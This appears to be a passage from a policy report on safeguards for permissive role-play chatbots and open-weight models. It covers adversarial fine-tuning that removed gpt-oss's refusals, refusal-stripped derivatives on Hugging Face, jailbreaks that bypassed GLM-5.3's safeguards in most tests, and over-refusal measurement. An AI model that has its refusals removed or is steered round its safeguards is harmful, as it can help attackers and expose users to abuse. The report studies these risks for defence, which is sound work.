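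Microsoft didn't treat the extra training as sufficient and told developers to add content filters and monitor use. Few developers seem to have used the model. One copy of its Hugging Face page shows 284 downloads in the previous month, while a copy of the R1 1776 page shows 57,030, though the copies may date from different months. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* records that no host on the marketplace has served the model since 12 December 2025. Developers who prefer the safer derivative may therefore have to host it themselves.

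### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Perplexity and Microsoft tested the models they released, while OpenAI also tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

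OpenAI researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it when it did. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and separately in hacking. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost every test. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

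OpenAI also asked how much capability gpt-oss would add beyond existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

This comparison has two biases that work in opposite directions. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But it also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what attackers might get out of the public version. That makes gpt-oss look less dangerous than it would beside the public version.

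Timing also affected the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, which fell during OpenAI's assessment because competing models improved. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the hostile version of gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the hostile version.

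In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this approach as "based on a moving target" and lacking external oversight. The second criticism is only partly fair because outside experts reviewed the methods, although OpenAI made the final decision itself. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

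OpenAI's results are a reason to worry less about biological weapons with gpt-oss than with a more capable model. But OpenAI's hostile training didn't cover self-harm or explicit role-play, so the developer of the fiction service would still have to test the model for those itself.

### The dispute about marginal risk

Marginal risk is how much a model or product changes risk compared with a chosen baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the concept prominent in debates about open models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics and defenders often disagreed because they assumed different things about what attackers could already do. Their framework explained why the marginal risk was low in some cases, but they found too little research to estimate it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

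Developers have strong reasons to choose safeguards based on marginal risk, which is the risk a chatbot adds beyond what is already available elsewhere. Refusing to repeat what is in any chemistry textbook annoys students without protecting anyone. Without a comparison to existing sources, a developer could justify blocking almost anything that has ever contributed to harm.

Companies choose different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several in use, including earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Older safety-critical industries usually use a stable standard to judge whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. If every AI company compares its model with the latest competitor's, risk can grow in steps that each look harmless. Ten successive releases, each 5% riskier than the one before,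 would raise the risk by 63%.

*Beyond the Binary* wants makers to release a model openly only if they can show that its risks are manageable, whatever others have already released. Tse and colleagues also set fixed limits, called red lines, and want makers of open-weight models to leave a wider safety margin because they can't restrict access later. Unusually, one of the organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, whose own open-weight GLM-5.3 Abliteration is now sold without refusals.

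A chatbot developer that keeps its weights private can still change its filters or close accounts after release, so it may not need as wide a safety margin as the original model's maker. If it publishes its modified weights, it needs to be as careful as the maker, because it can't undo the release. For the same reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places particular emphasis on what happens before release.

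A developer should use as its baseline what its own users could already get today, with the effort they would realistically make. The most capable model in existence is usually the wrong baseline. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A developer who used Astra as the baseline could defend almost any help with hacking on the grounds that a better tool exists. But Astra has stronger safeguards because of these abilities, so most people can't use it to break into systems.

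A sensible compromise is to use marginal risk for most categories but set fixed limits for a few. Sexual content involving children is the clearest case. Its availability on other services doesn't justify a new service producing it, and isn't a legal defence. Detailed help with weapons that could kill many people also needs a fixed limit, because an error in estimating marginal risk could be catastrophic. For the other categories, the developer should record the baseline and its date, and check the baseline again when changing models.

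### Who should act?

Casper and colleagues focus on what model makers can do. Most of their 16 open problems concern training data, training methods that resist tampering, and tests of how a model behaves after tampering. They leave out content filters because anyone with the weights can easily disable them. They also leave out use policies because the paper covers only technical safeguards, though they agree that such policies are important.

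That choice makes sense for a model on someone's own computer, but it excludes most of what the developer of a hosted chatbot can do. The research on training data is also less encouraging for role-play than for weapons. Casper and colleagues report that removing data about whole scientific fields can make a model safer in a lasting way, while removing toxic text does much less to control its behaviour. Even in biology, the results are mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on the model's scores.

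Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides responsibility among makers, modifiers, hosts and app developers. After a workshop with GitHub, Srikumar and colleagues, writing for the same organisation, illustrate this with fake sexual images of real people. Makers can screen training data, makers and modifiers can add filters, hosts can restrict models built to produce such images, and app developers can detect the images and let people report them. They add that a host that runs models for customers can monitor use much as an app developer can.

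Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that shared responsibility can lead each company to assume that another has dealt with the problem. DeepSeek and Microsoft both told developers to add safeguards, but neither can check whether anyone did.

Thorn, a US child-protection organisation, asks each company to make its own commitments. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports on eleven companies, including Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the image-model site Civitai. The principles cover developing, releasing and maintaining models, with separate commitments on responsible hosting and on encouraging developers to take responsibility for safety. They apply to child sexual abuse and exploitation, and do not cover weapons or adult self-harm.

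One principle especially relevant to developers of erotic chatbots addresses the risk that an image, video or audio model trained on both adult sexual content and innocent depictions of children will combine the two. It doesn't mention text, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on erotic fiction would be wise to remove child characters from the training data and test the model for the same problem.

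Thorn's report relies on what companies told it or had already published, and Thorn didn't audit their claims. It also shows that a commitment may not apply to every company that makes it. Civitai said it had no training data to clean because it only hosts other people's models, and Thorn found no gap between that and what the company had promised. This is reasonable for a host, but it means the commitment on training data doesn't cover the people who upload models to the site.

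For a permissive chatbot, the developer is usually in the best position to act, because it knows what the product is for and can see how the parts work together. If the model's weights contain dangerous knowledge, the developer can't fix that, but it can choose another model. If it relies on the host for a safeguard, it should ask the host to confirm in writing that the safeguard is on, then test it with a few forbidden requests.

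## What should be monitored after release, and what if the host promises not to look?

Developers can learn from users' conversations what people actually ask for and whether a safeguard still works six months after launch, which tests before launch can't show. But if the host stores those conversations, they could be stolen.

### Four ways to monitor

Most hosts use one of four designs or a mixture of them.

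| Design | What it can detect | How fast | What a breach of the host exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs, some of which staff read | Almost anything, including slow escalation, linked accounts and cases the filters missed | At once if a filter flags it; otherwise days, or never | Every stored conversation, usually with the user's account |
| Automatic checks, with text deleted after a short period such as 30 days | Forbidden messages, and patterns that develop within the period | At once for a single message; days for a pattern | Up to 30 days of conversations, plus any flagged text the host keeps longer |
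| Counts without text | Accounts that often trigger the filters; sudden changes in flags or refusals | Minutes to days | Who used the service, when, and what kinds of flag they triggered |
| Zero retention, with chats on the user's device | Forbidden messages while the host processes them; later, only what users report | At once or not at all | Account details, but no past chats unless someone gets into the user's device |

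OpenAI uses the second design by default for developers who buy access to its models. It keeps prompts, replies and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it.

Keeping only counts of flags exposes much less than keeping the text, but nobody can go back and check whether a flag was right. Counts may therefore justify slowing an account down, but not closing it. A host could instead start keeping text only once an account has passed some threshold. OpenAI reserves the right to do something similar with business customers who have zero data retention. After warning a customer in writing, it may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag on particular models.

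A host can also keep only part of the text. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages a day, two automatic checks left about 280 flagged messages a day. If the host kept everything for 30 days, a leak could expose 30 million messages. If it kept only the flagged messages and 1,000 others chosen at random each day, a leak could expose about 38,000, or 99.9% fewer. However, the host would lose the ability to look back through an account's history when it discovers a new kind of abuse.

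### Can a host delete everything at once?

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks show up only across several interactions.

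Many customers disliked Anthropic's data retention rule, and the company had dropped it by early September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under the replacement, customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software checks for misuse over a rolling period and sends alerts to the customer. OpenAI's system also works on text that the customer controls, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert.

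*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because software that scans a conversation has to read it. Hackers and courts can also reach stored text. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because the company had never had their data.

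These systems would need changes to suit a companion app. A bank has security staff who can investigate an alert about an employee, but a companion app's customer is the person chatting. If that person asked for child abuse material, an alert sent only to them would only warn them. A host that sells access to developers could more easily use OpenAI's arrangement. The developer would keep the text, and the host would learn that an app had produced, say, 40 severe alerts in a week.

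Even if the host deletes everything after each reply, a filter can check much of a role-play for slow escalation, because each request usually includes the earlier messages. It would still miss escalation that a user spreads across several chats or accounts.

Zero retention also leaves a host with little evidence to give the police. For this reason, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero retention. Any operator that plans such an exception should state it next to its promise of zero retention.

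### What leaks have revealed

In September 2024, a hacker stole a database from Muah.AI, an erotic role-play app. *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry on the leak-checking site Have I Been Pwned, reports that 1.9 million email addresses were exposed. The breach also exposed image-generation prompts, many of which described child exploitation.

404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many Muah.AI users had tried to create chatbots that would role-play child sexual abuse. The prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which seemed to contain users' real names. The hacker had found weaknesses quickly and called the site "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together". eSafety's public guide, *Muah.AI*, says that information on the service is encrypted, but encryption evidently didn't prevent the breach.

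Lin and colleagues estimate that Muah.AI had little more than 14,000 active users, so most of the 1.9 million addresses probably belonged to people who had tried the site and left. Deleting the data of inactive accounts could have spared many of them from the breach, which exposed adults with lawful fantasies along with people who had asked for depictions of child abuse. The breach also shows that storing prompts doesn't protect anyone by itself, since the company already had a record of these requests.

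Some people told Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, that the requests were merely thoughts in someone's head. Some of Muah.AI's users also complained that any attempt to curb sexual images of young children went too far. Hunt expressed dismay at the reaction in *Weekly Update 421*. An operator that relies on its users to report such material should take these objections into account.

An April 2026 breach of a similar service, My Lovely AI, affected over 100,000 users. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* counts 113,000 explicit prompts in the data, nearly 70,000 of them tied to a user ID, and warns users to expect sexual extortion.

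A developer's privacy promise depends on every company that handles the messages, and companies between the app and the model can leak chats too. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found that 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models, had left 17.6 million files in open online storage. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that a criminal found the files.

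In March 2025, the security company UpGuard looked for servers running llama.cpp, free software for running open-weight models, and found about 400 (UpGuard, 2025). Of these, 117 exposed their users' prompts to anyone on the internet. Most of the 117 showed only a standard test question or nothing, but three were running long erotic role-plays.

Two of the three were busy. UpGuard recorded their prompts once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios involved sex with fictional children described as 7 to 12 years old.

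Five of the 108 scenarios is 4.6%, but data from two servers on one day can't establish a rate for role-play chatbots in general. The figure is also a share of scenarios rather than messages, and the longest scenario ran to 150 messages that day. According to WIRED's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, UpGuard couldn't identify the websites or services behind the servers, so it had no obvious operator to warn. The users presumably didn't know that strangers could read their messages.

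### What Venice can and can't see

Venice keeps users' chat history in their browsers, so it should have no archive like Muah.AI's to lose. But its descriptions of this protection differ. One help page says that Venice "doesn't see your conversations". Another, *Who can access my data and chat conversations?*, says that nobody at Venice and no third party can access them. Venice's technical documentation, *Privacy*, says only that the company doesn't store or log prompts and replies in normal use.

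The narrower claim fits the design better. A message normally passes through Venice's servers to whoever runs the model, and it must be readable for the model to answer it. If Venice does what it says, a hacker, a curious employee or a court will find no past conversations on its servers. But nothing in the ordinary design stops Venice or its suppliers from copying messages as they pass through, and users can't check whether they do.

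Each model on Venice has one of four privacy modes, which determines how much a user has to trust Venice. The last column of the table is inferred from where readable text is available, and doesn't show which filters Venice runs.

| Mode | Who handles readable text | Where a filter could run |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice's servers and an outside provider, which doesn't learn the user's identity from Venice | At Venice or the provider |
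| Private | Venice's servers and a host bound by contract to delete the text | At Venice or the host |
| Trusted execution | Venice's servers and a sealed part of the host's hardware, called an enclave | At Venice or inside the enclave |
| End-to-end encrypted | The user's device and the enclave | On the device or inside the enclave |

In the anonymous mode, the provider can read every prompt, so the statement that no third party can access chats is wrong for that mode. Hiding the account name also does little to protect users who mention their name and town in the conversation.

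Venice says on its help pages that it records only an email address and an IP address. Its documentation lists other data it may process, including the time of each request, the model used, the number of tokens, wallet identifiers and details of the user's device. Such records could show that someone used a role-play model every night for a month, but not what they wrote.

A host that doesn't retain messages can still filter them during processing. Venice's interface can flag content that breaks the company's policies and indicate whether an image contains a minor. Venice doesn't say in its reference pages whether it checks ordinary text chats. ElectronHub, a small service that also promises not to log prompts, scans every request automatically. It blocks those involving child sexual abuse or instructions for making weapons, and doesn't store what it blocks.

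In three of the four modes, Venice's servers already handle every prompt, so the privacy objection to extending Safe Venice to text is weak. A filter on those servers could block a message or show a crisis number, add one to a count for the account, and then discard the text.

The objection is stronger for end-to-end encryption, which already disables features such as web search and memory because they need readable text outside the enclave. A host could still run a guard model inside the enclave and export only the number of flags, but it would have to build that system.

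Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, tested Venice's encrypted mode. He wrote a program for using it, so he has an interest in its success, but he reported many faults. The mode relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software is running. Bednar confirmed that Venice receives only encrypted text. An enclave run by another company, Phala, decrypts the message and passes it to the machine that runs the model.

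The attestation doesn't cover the model's weights or the software that serves them, so it can't prove which model replied. The settings also permit error logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence than a promise, and describes the protection in Venice's ordinary private mode as "mostly contractual".

Andrew Miller's public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests such services daily. In one set of results, a GLM-5 model on Venice passed most of the checks, but the dashboard could not get any attestation for Venice's encrypted uncensored model, whose users might want the encryption most. That may have been a temporary fault.

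Large companies make mistakes with this technology too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that WhatsApp's attestations originally contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and kept using them to impersonate the enclave.

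### What to measure

An operator should track at least five things, and can learn something about each of them without storing chats.

| Measure | With stored text | Without stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | Confirmed cases per million messages, and the time until someone acted | Filter flags by category; cases that users or outsiders report |
| Over-refusals | Share of refused messages that the policy allows | Refusals of a fixed set of allowed requests; a button for wrong refusals |
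| User reports | Share that staff confirm, and response time | The same, if users attach the chat |
| Repeat offenders | Accounts with several confirmed violations | Number and type of flags per account |
| Drift after updates | Random chats from before and after the change | The same test requests before and after; changes in the counts |

Raw totals are easy to misread. A fall in user reports may mean that the chatbot has improved, that it has lost users, or that the report button no longer works. Dividing reports by the number of active users accounts for lost users, and sending a test report every week checks that the button works.

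Flag counts are good for detecting drift. If a filter flags about 10,000 messages a day, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 200. A 10% rise the day after a model update therefore needs an explanation, though the cause could be a public holiday or one automated account rather than the update.

A host's updates can also change how a developer's chatbot behaves. Venice warns that it often adds and retires models. Each reply it sends includes a version number for its service and, if the model is due to be retired, a warning. A developer who records these can later match a change in the chatbot's behaviour to a change at the host, without keeping any user's text.

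### How many chats would someone have to read?

Suppose that a share *p* of all chats contain something severe, and a reviewer reads *n* chats chosen at random. The chance that none of them is severe is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So if the reviewer finds no severe cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The table assumes two minutes per chat.

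| Chats read, none severe | True rate is probably below | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 hours |

One person would have to read 30,000 chats, about six months of full-time work, and find no severe cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even then, a service with a million chats a day could have nearly 100 severe ones daily. If the reviewer finds a single severe case, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. Reviewers also miss some severe cases, and if they recognise only 80%, they need to read 37,500 chats to support the same claim.

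Reading chats at random is a poor way to find rare, severe cases. Reading chats that the filter scored just below its threshold would be more productive, but the operator can't use them to estimate the overall rate without correcting for how they were chosen. The operator can also test the filter on known examples of forbidden text and count how many it catches, without using any user's chats. The operator should get legal advice before running this test for sexual content involving children, because even test material can be illegal.

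Reading a random sample of chats works much better for measuring over-refusals, which are common enough that a small sample will contain many. If 40% of 400 randomly chosen refusals are mistakes, the true share is probably between 35% and 45%. Volunteers could supply these chats, which would protect everyone else's privacy. Volunteered chats would be useless for estimating severe abuse, however, because people who ask for illegal material are unlikely to volunteer.

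### What needs no chat logs

Scheduled retests are the most dependable substitute. The developer sends the same allowed and forbidden requests through the live product every week, even if it has changed nothing. Each round needs roughly 600 forbidden requests to give the developer an 80% chance of noticing that the compliance rate on them has risen from 2% to 5%. Some tests should be long role-plays, to catch gradual escalation.

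**Outside testers** try things the developer didn't think of. A podcaster found that Nomi encouraged suicide, and journalists found that Chai's new crisis message didn't stop dangerous answers. A developer can make such discoveries more likely by publishing a contact address, giving researchers test accounts, and promising in writing not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. The promise should list which tests are off limits.

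**Complaint channels** can work under zero retention if the user supplies the text. DuckDuckGo requires the companies behind its AI chat service to delete prompts and replies immediately, but users can choose to share a conversation when they send feedback, which DuckDuckGo then stores and reviews. This works for reporting wrong refusals and bad replies to someone in distress. Users who got the forbidden material they wanted won't report it, so parents and other outsiders also need a way to complain.

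**Incident databases** collect failures across many products. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the servers UpGuard found, with copies of the news coverage. A developer can search it for incidents involving the same model, host or kind of product, and turn each relevant case into a new test. The developer can also submit its own incidents, separately from any report the law requires.

These databases can't show how common a problem is, because they depend heavily on what journalists and researchers publish. Some entries also need checking against their sources. OECD's *AI Companion Chatbots Expose Australian Children to Harmful Content*, an entry with an AI-written summary and classification, covers eSafety's report on four companion services. The entry says the chatbots directly harmed children, whereas eSafety's notices mainly established which safeguards were missing.

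Monitoring public applications matters most to people who publish a derivative model, because they receive no logs from those who run it. Casper and colleagues call for research into better methods of tracing where open-weight models come from and how people use them.

Some evidence of how a released model is used is already public. The three role-play servers in UpGuard's study revealed which models they were running: Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b. The publishers of those derivatives could have learned from the study what at least one operator was doing with them. A modifier can also search model hubs for further derivatives, and search app directories and code-sharing sites for products that name the model, as the research firm 10a Labs does on a larger scale.

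A modifier should search only product descriptions and other information that operators meant to publish. Reading users' exposed prompts would intrude on them again, and UpGuard's findings already show what such prompts can contain. The search will miss any app that hides or renames its model, as Muah.AI did with two Dolphin models, and anyone who runs the model privately at home.

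## When should a chatbot or a model be withdrawn, and what does that achieve?

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, someone has to decide how much to withdraw. A company can remove one feature or block access from one country, an app store can drop an app, a host can stop serving a model, and a model hub can delete the model's files. The table gives an example of each.

| What is withdrawn | Case | What stopped | What carried on |
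|---|---|---|---|
| A feature | Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | Sexual role-play, in every country | The app and its characters |
| Access from a country | Talkie's website, November 2026 | Web access in Australia and Britain | Web access elsewhere |
| An app store listing | Talkie on Apple's App Store, November 2026 | New iPhone downloads | Installed copies, the Android app |
| A hosted model | Gemma in Google's AI Studio, October 2025 | Use through that website | Access through the API, downloaded copies |
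| Files on a hub | A GLM-5.3 derivative on Hugging Face, October 2026 | New downloads of that derivative | Similar derivatives, existing copies |

### A feature, an app and a country

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that the company responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. Characters that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". This withdrawal was much broader than the problem, because the regulator was worried about children in Italy, while most of the people who lost the feature were presumably adults elsewhere.

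Apple's removal of Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, was too narrow. Talkie had an adult rating, but users stated their own age. Journalists at ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that its characters had sent sexual and abusive messages to children. Apple took the app off its store worldwide (The Express Tribune, *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*, 2026). But copies already on iPhones kept working (Faisal, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, 2026), and the app was still on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads (Prokerala, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026).

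Apple therefore mainly stopped new iPhone users from joining the roughly 11 million people who used Talkie each month. It had also removed the app in 2024 over content that users had created, and MiniMax released a new version in 2025. A removal can still put pressure on a company that depends on its app. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in over 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, so the company has a strong reason to fix whatever Apple objects to, but not necessarily anything else.

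Days after Apple removed its app, Talkie blocked web users in Australia and Britain, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). The journalists who had exposed the problem worked in those two countries. But Talkie is particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, where children could presumably still open the website. Blocking a country makes sense when the problem is local, such as a legal duty that the company can't yet meet, but it is a poor response to characters that behave badly in every country.

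MiniMax develops the models behind Talkie, according to RoboRhythms' *Is Talkie AI Safe for Your Privacy and Data*, but the review does not specify which version the app uses. MiniMax has published the weights of some models, including M1, and it is unclear whether Talkie uses any of these. If it does, people could build a similar app on the same weights even if Talkie shut down.

### A hosted model

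In 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive that the company's open-weight model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and supported it with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developing AI apps, but kept it available through its API. According to TechCrunch's account, reproduced in Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), Google said it removed Gemma because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions, a use Google had never intended.

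The withdrawal fits this explanation well, since it closed the route that the general public was most likely to use. But it didn't make the model more truthful. A developer could still build a chatbot on Gemma that repeated the accusation, and Google couldn't change the copies people had downloaded. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) overlooks those copies when it suggests that such restrictions keep large models out of the public's hands.

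The activist Robby Starbuck had already sued Google, alleging that its models, including Gemma, had made equally serious false claims about him. Google still kept Gemma in AI Studio until a senator complained. It may have had other reasons for acting when it did, but a company should respond to the harm a fault can do, whoever reports it.

### Files on a hub

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and Z.ai wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Three days later, Abliteration launched its version of the model with refusals removed, so the extra work evidently didn't prevent deliberate modification.

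In early October, Hugging Face took down another GLM-5.3 derivative, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in November that the same uploader still offered a second GLM-5.3 derivative that did not refuse requests, to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive security and reported testing its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of the three models.

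Removing that one derivative probably made little difference to attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, so many attackers wouldn't need a modified copy. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, but they acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders too.

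Few people could have run the deleted files at home anyway, since KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes.

### What Hugging Face's rules cover

Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces the clause. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either purpose. Even a model made for attacks may be within the rules, because penetration testers have permission to break into the systems they test. On this reading, the derivative tested on ransomware looks like a clearer violation than the one Hugging Face removed.

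Another clause, which could reach further, requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas. Refusals help reduce this risk, so Hugging Face could argue that deliberately removing them breaks the rule unless the uploader adds another protection. The company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning changes, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

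ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists measures Hugging Face can take short of deleting a model, such as asking the uploader for changes, making the content less prominent, or labelling it as unsuitable for some audiences. The company can also go further and disable access or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

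Much of the enforcement depends on users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that reporting a model opens a public discussion. This makes the process more transparent, but it could also prompt people to download the model while it is still available. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a Hugging Face spokesperson, asked about tools for making fake sexual images, said staff were always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report it. She didn't answer when asked whether the company searched for such tools itself.

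The company's moderation also seems weak for Spaces, the apps that run on its own site. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these apps checked the output, and none checked the user's request.

This test covered only code written by the Spaces' creators, so it couldn't detect a filter that Hugging Face ran separately. The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only error messages and received nearly 800 sexual requests in a week. If Hugging Face had a filter for requests, it didn't stop those. The company could require Spaces to have a filter, because it runs them and can switch them off.

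### Should a hub carry uncensored models?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks that differs from offering the result to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without refusals were "certainly problematic". Kurtz has a commercial interest, since his company sells protection against attacks.

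Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, answers that removing them merely "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, whoever asks the question is responsible for what happens next. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Hugging Face has its own reason to value open models for security work. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the company. Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which didn't work. The analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack material, which a provider's safeguards can easily misclassify as an attack. The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model on their own servers. Whether they need one with its refusals removed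 depends on how often the original model declines such work.

A hub could address both sides' concerns by restricting models according to what they can do. Deleting a small, old chatbot that writes erotica would inconvenience its users and protect almost nobody. The hub could verify the identity of anyone downloading a derivative of a model as capable at hacking as GLM-5.3. Asking people to accept conditions is a much weaker safeguard, because anyone can agree to them.

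It would also help if hubs judged a model by more than its name. GitHub considers how a project is configured as well as how its creators market it, though that rule covers sexual and extremist material, not hacking. If a hub removes only models that openly advertise attacks, uploaders will soon learn to write less explicit descriptions.

### What removing more models would achieve

The best data on how many repositories wider removals could cover come from 10a Labs, which studied uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and found 17,727 candidate repositories. They used GPT-5 to classify these and excluded about 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories contained 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious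 datasets.

Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but the copies were unevenly spread. One account had published 192 originals, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of them. Without that account, the average falls to 1.9.

At least 1,055 accounts published original models with the refusals removed, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the copies that are easy to run at home, and the largest of them takes requests from users. Only about a quarter of the accounts that published originals also made copies.

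10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. The study classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Dolphin models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because they are readily available in the Ollama library, where users can install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

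These figures make it possible to estimate what different removals would reach. Percentages of files refer to originals and compressed copies together.

| Removal | What it would reach | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| All originals on Hugging Face | 3,471 repositories, or 30% of files | All 8,164 compressed copies |
| The three accounts that made the most copies | About 4,200 copies, or 36% of files | All originals and about 3,960 copies |
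| All originals and copies on Hugging Face | All 11,635 repositories | Merged models, other hubs and downloaded files |
| Dolphin models in the Ollama library | New installations of up to 499 applications | Installed copies, and downloads from elsewhere |
| Venice's hosted service | Its own users and up to 77 applications on GitHub | Copies of the Venice Edition |

Deleting only the original models would achieve the least, because most people who run a model at home want a compressed copy. The Venice Edition had 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face. Uploaders would also replace the deleted originals. They published about 89 new ones a month until a tool automated much of the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. At the later rate, they would replace all 3,471 in a little over ten months.

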